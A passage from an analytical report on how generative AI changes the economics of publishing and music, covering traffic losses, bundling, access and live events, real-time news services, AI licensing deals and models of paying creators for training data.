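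The loss was concentrated among the 50 biggest sites. For sites ranked 51 to 100 it was about half as large and could be due to chance, and for those ranked 101 to 500 there was no loss. After about 20 weeks, the estimate for the main sample was no longer distinguishable from zero, by which time most of the publishers had blocked, leaving few to compare them with. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. This is decent evidence that blocking brought no extra readers, and weaker evidence that it drove many away. A publisher might still block to have something to sell to AI companies later.

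The same study found that, compared with big retail sites, newspaper sites added 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, after ChatGPT came out, but did not publish more text. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move toward formats that AI can't easily copy. But some of those buttons and forms may be sign-up boxes and paywalls, and the sites also added 50% more advertising and tracking technology, which readers wouldn't pay for. Claude can now make interactive graphics, as Newman's test with the British heatwaves showed, so a chart that readers can filter is less of a defence than it was in 2023.

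Hiring didn't fall either. Advertisements for editors, reporters and other content staff rose after November 2022 relative to those for other jobs at the same publishers. This is evidence against large publishers quickly replacing journalists with AI, but a company can lay off 50 reporters and still advertise for five. Job advertisements at 30 large publishers also reveal little about regional papers that have stopped advertising jobs.

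### Losses that began before AI

Mid-market publishers were already in decline before generative AI, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI is emptying the middle of the market. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, described journalism as standing on a burning platform around the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Audiences had moved to digital media, which broke business models built on print and broadcasting, and publishers faced far more competition for attention and advertising. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* blames Alphabet and Meta's hold on advertising, and the decisions of social networks and search engines to show less news. Newsletters and podcasts grew partly as a way to reach audiences without relying on those companies.

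Online subscriptions also push news toward a superstar market, with or without AI. Before the web, a family in Leeds or Cleveland chose among a few papers sold nearby. Now it can subscribe to any paper in its language, so regional papers have to compete with national ones.

The timing of the traffic losses also fits more than one cause. Among Zhao and Berman's 30 newspapers, total visits dropped in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. But search visits held up until May 2024, and the early losses were in direct visits, from people who went straight to the site. ChatGPT can hardly have caused those losses, because in early 2023 its training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't report current news. Direct and search visits fell together only after Google introduced AI Overviews, but Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024.

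Tobitt's figures suggest other causes too. Between May 2023 and November 2025, visits from Google search fell 21%, while visits from all outside sources, including Google search, fell 24%. Visits from the other sources must therefore have fallen by more than 24%. AI summaries on Google can't explain why social networks and other websites sent fewer readers.

AI is probably the main cause of the fall in search visits since mid-2024, especially in the year to July 2026, but it can't explain most of the decline of mid-sized publishers over the past 20 years. Suppose a regional paper used to get 30% of its visits from search, and half its income depends on visits. If search visits fell 40% in a year, the paper would lose 12% of its visits and about 6% of its income. If AI caused two-thirds of that fall, it would account for a loss of about 4% of income. That is much less than the paper lost when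 classified advertising moved online, but it would put a paper whose profit margin had already fallen to 3% into loss.

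## Selling access instead of single works

A newspaper that earns less from its articles may still earn money by selling memberships or an evening with its political editor. The first half of the fifth premise is that money will move from finished works to access, meaning a continuing right to reach people, belong to a community, attend an event or use a bundle. Most of the figures come from music because it has gone furthest in this direction.

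### Why cheap songs can raise ticket prices

Suppose a fan would pay $60 in total to get to know a band's new album and then hear the band play it. If the album costs $15, she will pay at most $45 for the ticket, but if the album is free, she will pay up to $60.

Whether the ticket price rises depends on supply. The band can play only so many nights and the hall has only so many seats, so fans with an extra $15 bid against each other and the band can charge more. Cheap music also makes people want better headphones. But factories can make more headphones, so competition keeps the price near cost and buyers get the benefit. Sellers can earn much from a complement only if it is hard to produce more of it.

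This reasoning applies less well to generative AI than to the internet. File-sharing and streaming made a band's own songs nearly free, and everyone who heard them was a possible ticket buyer. AI instead makes competing songs nearly free, so someone who fills her evenings with AI-made jazz has less time to discover musicians whose concerts she might have gone to. AI music should raise demand for its own complements, such as headphones and good recommendations, but that doesn't help human musicians sell tickets. News publishers have a similar problem, because a chatbot that summarises an investigation gives away its contents without sending the publisher many readers who might buy something else.

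### What nobody can copy

The older version of the argument was about copying. Kevin Kelly's *Better Than Free* (2008) starts from the observation that the internet makes copies worthless, so creators have to sell what nobody can copy. Kelly, who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, listed eight such things:

- immediacy, or getting a work first
- personalisation
- interpretation, such as support for free software
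- authenticity
- accessibility, or having someone else store and organise everything
- embodiment, such as a concert or a leather-bound book
- patronage, or paying in order to support the creator
- findability, or help in discovering good work

Stephen Downes, in a response also called *Better Than Free*, objected that anything an algorithm can reproduce can also be copied, and gave personalisation as an example. He was right about personalisation. Kelly imagined publishers editing a book to suit what each buyer had already read, and a chatbot can now do that for pennies. Chatbots can also explain how to use free software, though a company may still pay for someone to call when the software breaks.

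Kelly (2026) kept all eight qualities when he revised *Better Than Free* for the author Tim Ferriss's blog, and wrote that AI isn't very good at them "yet". Embodiment and patronage look the safest, because embodiment needs a physical thing or a person in the room, and patronage needs somebody the buyer wants to support.

Shapiro goes further, arguing that if content itself stops making a profit, media companies will have to own the things it promotes, as Disney does with its toys and theme parks.

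This hurts companies that sell only content. Amazon can afford to lose money on a film if the film makes people spend more in its shop, and a studio with no shop has to compete with that price. Bertrand's two sellers stopped cutting prices at marginal cost because they had nothing else to sell, but a company with a profitable complement can keep its price below marginal cost.

### Why a bundle beats single sales

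A bundle is the simplest kind of access. Suppose reader A values a newspaper's sports coverage at $8 a month and its politics coverage at $2, while reader B values sports at $2 and politics at $8. If the paper sells the two separately, it earns the most by charging $8 for each. A buys sports, B buys politics, and the paper earns $16. At $2 each, both readers would buy both, but the paper would earn only $8. The two together are worth $10 to each reader, so a $10 bundle earns $20.

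A bundle can earn more than separate sales when readers value its sections differently. Suppose one reader values sport at $8 and politics at $2, and another values them the other way round. A $10 bundle sells to both and earns $20, while selling each section at $8 earns $16. If both readers valued sport at $8 and politics at $2, separate sales would also earn $20. Bundling also requires that supplying readers with sections they hardly want costs very little. If each section in the first example cost $3 per reader to deliver, separate sales would make a profit of $10 and the bundle only $8. Stored articles meet this condition more easily than AI answers do.

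The advantage of bundling grows with the number of items, as Bakos and Brynjolfsson showed in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999). Suppose each reader values each article at a random amount between nothing and 20 cents. The best price for a single article is 10 cents, which half of readers will pay, so 100 articles sold separately bring in $5 per reader. Over 100 articles, the ones a reader likes and the ones that bore her roughly balance out. About 96% of readers value the whole set at more than $9, so a $9 bundle brings in about $8.60 per reader. Bundling works less well when tastes are correlated, for instance if people who are bored by one article are bored by most of them.

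Gina Chua of the Tow-Knight Center, a journalism centre in New York, argues in *Business Case* (2026) that subscribers buy the promise of a bundle. They expect a newspaper to publish things they will want over the coming year, without knowing what those things will be. Chua adds that bundles hide cross-subsidies. Some people subscribe for the sport and hate the politics, and others the reverse. If every story had to pay for itself, only the most popular ones would be worth producing.

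AI companies can summarise an article as soon as it appears, but they can't yet summarise the future articles that a subscription promises. This protects subscriptions only if readers expect the summaries to be inadequate, because otherwise they can wait for the summaries instead of subscribing.

AI can also break up a bundle by giving away part of it. Suppose a chatbot gives A and B all the sport they want for free. The newspaper then has only politics to sell, which is worth $2 to A and $8 to B, so it earns the most by charging $8 and losing A. Its revenue falls from $20 to $8, even though its politics coverage is just as good. The chatbot's own subscription is a much larger bundle, covering every subject for one monthly price, which gives it a mathematical advantage over smaller bundles.

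### Caterers and restaurateurs

Chua compares publishers that sell articles to AI companies with caterers who sell food wholesale. The food may be excellent, but the caterers never find out who eats it or what those people like. A restaurant also sells its atmosphere and service, and its staff know, for example, which regular customer always wants wholewheat toast. On this view, publishers who argue only about how much AI companies should pay them have already accepted being wholesale suppliers with no direct relationship to their readers.

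The restaurant analogy includes neighbourhood diners as well as restaurants with two Michelin stars, so Chua isn't only advising publishers to move to the premium end. Its weakness is that AI companies are becoming restaurateurs too, since they learn what people want from users' questions, as Fang points out.

### Membership, community, events and contact

With **membership and patronage**, the scarce thing is a person or cause that people want to support. Chua notes that someone may donate to the *Guardian* without ever reading it, much as people join a gym and never go. AI-generated articles are no substitute for what such a donor is paying for. Kelly thinks people will pay if it is easy, the amount is reasonable and they are sure the money reaches the creator. When Radiohead let fans name their own price for an album, they paid about $5 a download. Many readers also pay for Kelly's two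 newsletters, which are free.

**Community.** A community needs people who care about the same thing. In Stratechery's *Content and Community*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that chatbots are bad at creating communities because each person gets a different answer, so nobody can discuss it the next day. He compares publications to sport, which gives people something to talk about even if they never play. But millions of people can hear the same AI-made song, just as they can a human one, so his argument applies only to private answers. Thompson also admits that it isn't clear how creators would make money from these communities. A company that runs the forum might earn more than the writer whose work the members discuss.

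Live events sell seats, dates and the performer's presence, which stay scarce even though AI can make recordings. BBVA OpenMind's *The Internet's Influence on the Production and Consumption of Culture* reports that the internet, too, hurt recorded music and film far more than theatre and dance. It also describes live performance as hard to make very profitable.

A creator can also sell personal contact, but one person has only so much time. Ferriss cites the writer Derek Sivers, who says he replies to every personal email, and the author Boyd Varty, who runs five-day wildlife-tracking retreats with personal coaching. A chatbot can also coach, and may do it well, so the premium depends on the customer wanting this particular coach.

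### What access earns in music

Recorded music has mostly changed from selling works to selling access. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY*, streaming supplied 69.6% of revenue, and paid subscriptions alone supplied 52.4%. Those subscriptions brought record companies and artists about $16.6 billion from 837 million users, or about $20 per user for the year.

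The price of this access has risen while the number of songs has grown rapidly. Houghton (2026), in *Goldman Sachs 2026 Music Report*, writes that streaming services raised their prices above the old $9.99 a month and lost few customers. Goldman Sachs expects them to raise prices every one to two years, and expects AI features such as remixing tools to add about 10% to subscription revenue by 2035. So far, the growing supply of cheap songs has reduced what each song earns but not what people pay for the whole catalogue.

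Some of the growth is in single works, though. Music Week's *IFPI* (2026) reports that vinyl revenue rose 13.7% in 2025, faster than the 8.8% for subscriptions. A record is scarce because it is a physical object, but the buyer gets a finished work and no continuing right to anything. RIAA's *2026 Mid-Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026) shows that American vinyl and CD sales also grew by double digits in the first half of 2026, although streaming still made up 82% of revenue.

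Concerts appear to be the clearest case of money moving to a complement, but by a rough estimate consumers spend more on recorded music. Goldman Sachs puts live music at $37.4 billion in 2025 and recorded music at $31.7 billion. The recorded figure counts only what record companies and artists received after streaming services took their cut. The bank's total for the whole industry is $112.5 billion, and its growth forecast for music publishing implies about $20 billion for publishing. Subtracting live music and publishing leaves roughly $55 billion for recorded music.

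Goldman Sachs expects live music to grow 5.7% a year until 2035 and recorded music 5.9%, or 6.3% if measured by what consumers pay. If these forecasts are right, concerts and recordings will have about the same shares of the money in 2035 as they do now.

### Who keeps the money from a concert

Selling a scarce complement doesn't guarantee a good profit. The table shows the 2025 results of Live Nation, a concert promoter that also owns the ticket seller Ticketmaster (Live Nation, 2026). Profit here means adjusted operating income, which leaves out depreciation and some other costs.

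| Part of the business | Revenue | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | $20.9 billion | $687 million | 3.3% |
| Ticketing | $3.1 billion | $1,134 million | 37% |
| Sponsorship | $1.3 billion | $845 million | 64% |

Concerts brought in 83% of Live Nation's revenue but only about a quarter of its three divisions' combined profit. That profit was about $4.30 for each of the 159 million people who attended. The company spent nearly $15 billion on artists and shows, because stars are scarcer than companies that can hire a stadium. Concerts then help bring in ticket fees and sponsorship, just as Shapiro says songs help sell concerts.

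Small venues also depend on selling complements. In 2025, British grassroots music venues took £179.2 million from live music and spent £255.9 million putting it on, according to the events magazine Access All Areas. Drinks and food covered most of the gap. Chua's remark that restaurants earn better margins on drinks than on food applies almost literally to these venues.

### What creators and publishers earn from other things

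Shapiro writes that the biggest YouTubers and podcasters now earn more from snack foods, drinks, merchandise, courses and live events than from their videos and shows, but gives no figures. The best-known sum is the $41.75 million that the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson raised on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where fans paid extra for early copies, leather-bound hardcovers and boxes of gifts. But the campaign was for four new novels, so it is hard to say how much of the money was for the extras rather than the stories.

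Direct sales can be worth a lot to less famous artists too. Houghton reports that the music shop Bandcamp passes on an average of 82% of what fans spend, or $8.20 from a $10 album. At 0.4 cents a play, an artist needs about 2,050 streams to earn the same. Nearly half of fans pay more than the minimum when a site lets them choose the price. People who visit an artist's own shop are already fans, though, so these figures are weak evidence of what ordinary listeners would pay.

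The evidence on news publishers is thinner. Events contributed to Condé Nast's growth in 2025, but it isn't clear how much, or whether a regional paper without famous magazines could do the same. Thompson's newsletter, *Stratechery*, charges $15 a month, and at that price 1,000 subscribers would bring in $180,000 a year. That would pay one writer very well but would cover only a small part of the payroll for a newsroom of 80.

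### The famous gain most

Selling access scales badly for most people because it takes up their time. Suppose an author gives 40 talks a year at $20 a ticket. If 200 people come to each, the talks bring in $160,000. If only 15 come, the talks bring in $12,000, which may not cover trains and hotels. The work is the same in both cases, and an author with small audiences doesn't have time to make up the difference by giving hundreds more talks.

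British figures fit this. UK Music's *This Is Music 2026* (2026) credits stadium tours by Oasis, Coldplay and Dua Lipa with driving the growth in live music in 2025. It reports strong income growth among top and mid-level artists, while the incomes of musicians on average earnings fell behind inflation. Small venues, where unknown bands start out, are also struggling. Music Venue Trust (2026), which represents such venues in Britain, found that 53% of them made no profit in 2025 and that the touring circuit was still shrinking.

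Kelly's answer is "1,000 True Fans". If 1,000 people each pay a creator $100 a year, the creator earns $100,000 and doesn't need to be famous. He concedes that finding those thousand people is the hard part, and AI makes it harder by adding millions of works for them to look through. Kelly hopes that AI will also get better at introducing creators with very unusual interests to the few people who share them. One commenter on his revised essay was less optimistic, and said that patronage suits people with huge followings and felt like an impossible climb for anyone else.

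### Too many sellers of access

If every publisher starts a membership scheme and a conference, each will probably earn less from them. This may already be happening with concerts. The 100 biggest tours took in $8.9 billion in 2025, according to the concert magazine Pollstar (2025), which was 60.8% more than in 2019 but 6.1% less than the record set in 2024. In mid-2026, Pollstar (2026) reported 8.6% more shows in North America than a year earlier but 7.8% lower average takings per show, so total takings were almost unchanged. Average ticket prices fell only 2.4%, so each show also sold about 5% fewer tickets on average.

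One weak half-year could reflect which stars were on tour, and Live Nation still increased its revenue by 9% in the second quarter of 2026. Events also vary more than news summaries do. A birdwatching weekend doesn't compete with a breakfast for property developers, so publishers with clear specialities could add many events before competing for the same attendees. General-interest papers in the same city would reach that point sooner.

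### Reporting with nothing to sell beside it

An investigation into a council's contracts has no obvious complement to sell with it. Few people would buy a T-shirt about it, and the companies that might sponsor a dinner may be the ones under investigation. Chua notes that it is hard to price a single story high enough to cover its cost, especially an investigative one.

Subscriptions to the whole newspaper can pay for an investigation. If a regional paper has 8,000 subscribers who pay $8 a month, a $50,000 investigation takes 52 cents a month from each subscription for a year. Many subscribers would never notice, and some would be proud to pay it. The danger is that the paper loses the people who subscribed for the match reports and the weather, as it lost reader A in the example, and with them the money that used to pay for the reporting. Patronage can fill part of the gap for national titles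 like Mediapart, but reporting on a small-town scandal has fewer potential patrons.

### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, may compete with paid human contact. They cost little and are always available. Someone who mainly wants company or encouragement could find them a close substitute for a paid community or a coach, though they are a poor substitute for a reply from one particular writer. Even people who want that reply have less time for a fan forum if they spend their evenings talking to a chatbot.

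Creators could also sell AI versions of themselves. A novelist's chatbot could talk to a million readers at once, so the novelist's time would no longer limit how many could get a reply. But readers valued a reply partly because the novelist had taken the time to write it. Once they suspect that a chatbot wrote the reply, they have the same problem as the travellers who couldn't tell which Lisbon guides were human, and even a writer who answers every email personally may have trouble proving it.

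## Selling real-time information and checking, to people and to AI systems

The second half of the fifth premise is that money will move to real-time services, which supply information or checking as events happen. A newspaper can sell these even if it has no concerts or conferences to offer. News agencies have sold them to newspapers and banks for more than a century. AI companies now buy them too, because a model has no information about events after its training ended unless somebody supplies it.

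### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a story's value halves every six hours, and the outlet that found it earns money only until rivals copy it. The outlet captures 50% of the value if rivals take six hours, 11% if they take one hour, and 2% if they take ten minutes. With a lead of *t* hours, it captures 1 − 2^(−*t*/6) of the value.

Real leads are often short. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, tracked about 25,000 stories across everything that French news outlets published online in 2013. Other outlets took 169 minutes on average to report a story after it broke, but under four minutes for a quarter of the stories. In the example, a 169-minute lead would capture about 28% of the value, and a four-minute lead about 0.8%.

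The outlets that found the stories did better than this. Only about a third of what the French media published was original, but Cagé and colleagues estimate that original content drew between 45% and 61% of reading. This estimate is rough because they worked it out from shares on social media. The average copy reproduced only 9.4% of the article it came from, and some readers switched to the outlet that had done the reporting.

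If the producer keeps half the remaining value after rivals copy the story, it earns 51% of the total with a ten-minute lead and 55% with a one-hour lead. Far more of that comes from its reputation than from its head start. AI threatens the protection that reputation gives, because a chatbot can restate every fact in an article in new words and leave the reader with no second version to compare. If the producer keeps only a tenth of the remaining value after copying, it earns 12% with a ten-minute lead.

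### Why traders pay more than readers

A ten-minute lead is worth much more when the buyer's interest fades in minutes.

| Buyer | Value halves every | Share captured by a ten-minute lead |
|---|---|---|
| Share trader | Minute | 99.9% |
| Radio newsroom | Hour | 11% |
| General reader | Six hours | 2% |

Once a trader has seen a news story, she has no reason to pay for it, so it makes sense for a news agency to sell its alerts in advance, under contract. If 200 firms each pay $10,000 a year, the agency earns $2 million however quickly rivals copy each story. Copyright doesn't protect bare facts, but the contract can forbid customers to pass the alerts on. Customers who pay for speed have little use for the second-fastest feed, though, so this market probably has room for only a few sellers.

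### Detection, checking and trading on the news

*Beyond the Artifact* gives examples of companies that sell parts of journalism separately from articles. AppliedXL, founded by a former *Wall Street Journal* executive, uses algorithms to detect newsworthy events in health and financial data streams. If a drug company quietly pushes back the end date of a clinical trial in a public register, an alert could reach an investor before any reporter notices. But anybody can now have an AI agent watch a public register, and one commenter on the paper doubted that AppliedXL could compete with the big AI companies for long. AppliedXL would be safer if it had data that others can't get, or a better record of knowing which changes matter.

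Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, provide checking services. A single finding, such as that a photograph is fake, is as easy to copy as a scoop, but the ability to check the next thousand photographs is harder to copy. A broadcaster that receives 200 video clips in the first hour after an earthquake needs answers within minutes, and may pay a monthly fee to be sure of getting them. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, which raises demand for checking, but it also makes some checking cheaper. Customers may still pay as much for a checker's willingness to take responsibility for mistakes.

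Continuously updated analysis is easier to copy. At 6 to 64 cents a version, having AI rewrite an article every ten minutes for a day would cost $9 to $92. Almost any publisher can afford that, so the scarce part is the fresh facts that go into each version.

Hunterbrook combines a news outlet with a hedge fund, which trades on the outlet's findings before publication. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and the fund bets $5 million that a company's shares will fall. If they drop 10% when the story comes out, the fund makes $500,000. Copying helps the fund, because the price moves only if the news spreads. But the method works only for companies with traded shares, so it couldn't pay for an investigation into a council's contracts. It may also make readers wonder whether the fund's bets influenced the story, and Fang calls it ethically controversial. She gives no revenue for any of these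 companies, so they are evidence that people are trying to sell such services, but not that the services can support a newsroom.

### Do Bloomberg and Reuters work on thin margins?

Fang puts Bloomberg and Reuters at the cheap end of her barbell, with huge scale and thin margins. She is right about the scale. In the French data, an average of about six outlets used the same agency material, so a report that cost $600 to produce would need only $100 from each.

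The margins are harder to judge. Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters (2026), reported adjusted earnings of $651 million on revenue of $1.83 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 35.5%. That isn't thin, but 88% of the revenue came from services for lawyers, accountants and companies. The Reuters news agency brought in $232 million, up 12% on the year before, but we can't tell from the group's margin how much of that was profit.

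The growth came from higher licence income for the use of news in training AI, according to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026). Reuters had already paid for that reporting, so each additional licence costs it little and should widen its margin.

A Bloomberg terminal costs each user tens of thousands of dollars a year. It combines prices, news, trading tools and messaging, and traders don't treat a free news site as a substitute. Fang's classification seems to confuse information that is cheap to deliver with information that is cheap to buy. Many Bloomberg and Reuters headlines become commodities within minutes, but by then the customers who needed them first have already paid.

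The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has also relied mainly on wholesale supply. It earned 82% of its 2023 revenue from licensing content, according to eMarketer's *Google partners with Associated Press to strengthen Gemini's real-time data*. AP is a nonprofit, so this is evidence that contracts can pay for reporting, but not that they make large profits.

### From archives to live data

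AI companies use journalism in two ways. In training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text, which can be an old archive. In retrieval, a system fetches information to answer a particular question, and that information often has to be current.

AP's licensing deals have moved from archived stories to real-time information. In July 2023, OpenAI licensed part of AP's archive of text stories (Associated Press, 2023). In January 2025, Google announced a real-time AP feed for its Gemini chatbot in *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results*. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic licensed AP's polling data for election night. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that media executives had said only months earlier that the company believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content. Nobody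 has disclosed the price. A seller can most easily insist on payment for information like this polling data, which was useful for one night and hard to get elsewhere.

The wider market has moved in the same direction. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals in the newsletter *Media & the Machine*, has counted 99 of them. Most deals announced in 2024 included training, but it is now the emphasis in only about 40% to 50%, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Reuters still earns money from training, and Kelly doesn't think that market is finished. A large agency with a long, reliable archive may keep finding buyers after smaller publishers no longer can.

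The sums on record are large, but few publishers receive them.

| Buyer and seller | Sum on record |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | More than $250 million over five years |
| Meta and News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Google and the *New York Times* | $100 million |
| Anthropic and book authors (settlement) | About $1.5 billion, or $3,000 a book |

Before the settlement, a court had ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not on books it had downloaded from pirate sites, according to *Market Design for AI*. The $3,000 is therefore not a licence fee, and it is a poor guide to what an AI company would pay to train on a book it had obtained legally.

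News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, could be receiving about $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together. Judging by its latest quarter, that is around 1% of the company's revenue, but it might be a tenth of its profit if almost all of the money is profit. Rob Kelly calls this kind of income "gravy". It could keep a newsroom open without changing the publisher's main sources of income.

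Big licensing deals seem to be getting rarer. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) quotes a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Meta is still buying, though. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a new multiyear agreement, which Condé Nast's departing chief executive disclosed at a staff meeting. Meta is expanding its AI assistant, Muse, into new countries, where people will ask it about local news and shopping. Its deal with People Inc., another magazine publisher, gives it unlimited access for a flat fee, so People Inc. earns the same however often Muse uses its articles.

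### Paying by the page or by the answer

Publishers without a large contract can try to charge for each use. The table uses the four payment types in a guide from Prebid, an advertising software organisation, as described in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026).

| Type of payment | What the AI company pays for | Main weakness for the publisher |
|---|---|---|
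| Pay per access | Each page its crawler fetches | One fetch can supply many answers |
| Pay per use | Each permitted use, such as a summary | Uses are harder to count than fetches |
| Revenue share | A share of what its AI product earns | The AI company may decide who contributed what |
| Direct deal | Whatever the contract covers | The largest publishers get most of the deals |

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, let publishers charge crawlers $0.001 or more per page. At the minimum price, a million fetches would earn $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its cut. In the earlier advertising examples, an ordinary visitor was worth about a cent, ten times as much as a fetch. The difference grows if the AI company stores the page and uses that copy to answer 10,000 people, because the publisher still earns only a tenth of a cent, whereas 10,000 visits would have earned about $100.

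Paying for each use avoids this problem, and Cloudflare switched to it in July 2026. But Pachal cites research by the marketing company AirOps that found only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its answers. If the system fetched a fresh copy every time, a publisher would need about 0.67 cents per use to match 0.1 cents per fetch. If the system stores a copy, payment per use can bring in far more. A page considered for 1,000 questions and used in 150 answers would earn $1 at that rate, instead of 0.1 cents for a single fetch. Pages that aren't used in an answer may still have helped the system produce it, and publishers earn nothing for that help if they are paid only for citations.

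Google is testing a version of this. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays publishers when it judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an AI answer. Publishers see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it. The scheme has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones, perhaps because smaller publishers have less chance of a direct deal.

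The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL, wants to sell publishers' content together. Its first customer, Yahoo, pays a single fee that depends on what Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, earns (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*). The collective then divides the money among publishers, taking into account how much of their content an answer used and whether the answer credited them, according to an excerpt in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*. The revenue is again pooled, so extra articles from other publishers can dilute each member's share.

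Neither of those two factors rewards the outlet that found the story. If a local paper reveals that a hospital is closing and 20 other outlets rewrite the story, an AI system may retrieve one of the rewrites and pay its publisher. In the French data, excluding copying from agencies, only 3.4% of the articles named the competitor they had copied, so a payment system based on such credits would rarely pay the original outlet.

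### Why buyers set the price

Publishers can't easily hold out for higher prices, because AI companies can often get the same facts elsewhere. Data brokers such as Exa and Parallel crawl the web and sell what they collect. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) gives one estimate of this market's worth, about $1 billion. Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, or a tenth of a cent per page, the same as Cloudflare's old minimum. A publisher that asked for half a cent would be competing with a broker selling the same article for a fifth of the price. The chief innovation officer of People Inc. complains that these companies take content for free and resell it.

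Blocking the brokers is difficult. People Inc. sees tens of thousands of different bots a day and allows only 38, but some of the others get in by posing as Google's crawler or as ordinary readers. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, concludes that smaller newsrooms have little chance of keeping them out.

The law could strengthen publishers' position, because a publisher can ask for more for a licence when the AI company might otherwise lose a lawsuit. The US Department of Justice has told the court hearing the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft that training on publishers' work is fair use, but that an output reproducing a copyrighted work may not be. This leaves room for claims about AI answers. Publishers are still suing. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists cases by American newspapers against the browser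 company Brave and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing businesses, estimates that publishers could earn 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue through collective licensing. The estimate comes from a model of what the content contributes, and nobody is paying close to that much. Mid-sized publishers may get the least. Rob Kelly says that large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to discover them, while those in between have neither advantage. This supports Fang's forecast for mid-sized firms, though it is one observer's impression.

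### A model in which original work earns too little

Even if AI companies had to pay for training data, they might pay too little for the most original work. *Market Design for AI* analyzes a model with several creators and one AI company. Each creator estimates the best answer to a user's question. The estimate contains a personal error, which shrinks with effort, and a shared error, which comes from a common trend or prejudice. In this model, a creator is original if their work contains little of the shared error.

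Effort *h* costs a creator ½*ch*², where *c* sets how expensive effort is. The company offers *p* per unit of effort. The creator works until *h* = *p*/*c*, so the company pays *ph*, or *ch*². The company's revenue equals the precision of the answer it can build from all the estimates.

A fully original creator adds one unit of precision for each unit of effort *h*. The company therefore gains most at *h* = 1/(2*c*), which maximizes *h* − *ch*². Everyone together gains most at *h* = 1/*c*, which maximizes *h* − ½*ch*², so the original creator supplies only half the ideal effort. The loss is smaller with imitators because extra effort can't remove the error they share, which makes their ideal effort small to begin with. In a market of very many identical imitators, they supply about 79% of their ideal effort.

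The company still pays more for original work than for imitation, but the penalty is that original work falls further short of the ideal for society. Suppose there are 100 identical imitators and one fully original creator, *c* is 1 and the shared error has a variance of 1. By the model's equations, the company pays the original creator 0.5 per unit of effort and each imitator about 0.03.

The size of the shortfall depends on having only one buyer, but News Corp has sold to both OpenAI and Meta, and competition between buyers should raise the price. The model also assumes that the company can measure effort and that each question has a best answer. The second assumption fits a question about interest rates better than a request for a poem. The model covers payment for training, but the market is moving toward payment for answers.

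In a version that runs over time, a better AI model leads creators to rely on it more. Their work becomes more alike, and training on it makes the model worse. The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the creators and pays each according to their contribution to society's total gain. The Internet Licensing Collective already bargains for creators, but it pays by use and credit rather than originality. The remedy also assumes that the intermediary knows everyone's contribution, which no real organisation does.

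### A model in which payment increases displacement

Paying for training data can also make creators lose more sales to AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like a stock-image site. The platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, and images from an AI trained on that work.

This example follows their rules with made-up numbers. 1,000 customers stand in a line ordered by taste, with the weaker illustrator's style at one end and the stronger illustrator's at the other. The customer nearest the weaker illustrator would pay up to $40 for her picture, and the customer nearest the stronger one would pay up to $80 for his. Each customer further away would pay ten cents less than the one before. An AI picture is worth $60 to everyone, because customers can adjust it to their own taste. The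 illustrators get half the price of the pictures they sell, and the weaker one leaves if she earns less than $1,500.

| | No payment for training | Illustrators share half of AI revenue equally |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $30 | $70 |
| Price of an AI picture | $60 | $60 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's sales | 500 | 100 |
| AI pictures sold | 400 | 900 |
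| Weaker illustrator's income | $1,500 | $13,500 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $7,500 | $17,000 |
| Platform's income | $33,000 | $30,500 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they pay | $13,000 | $500 |

If the platform doesn't pay for training, it can't charge more than $30 for human work. At a higher price the weaker illustrator would sell too little and leave, and the platform would lose her training data. Once she gets a share of the AI revenue, she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human pictures and push most customers toward AI ones, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

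Displacement here means lost sales, even though both illustrators earn more. The extra money comes from customers. Given the choice, the platform would not share the AI revenue, because it earns $33,000 without sharing and $30,500 with sharing.

The result depends on each illustrator being able to make the AI worse by leaving. That is plausible with two illustrators but not with a million, and each of the million would also get only a tiny share of the revenue. Luo and colleagues find that paying creators according to how much their data improves the AI may not be enough to keep those who contribute little. Sales of human work can also recover if it takes a lot of effort to get a good picture from the AI. The model fits image sites better than news, because ChatGPT doesn't sell newspapers' articles alongside its answers.

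### Who sees the reader's question

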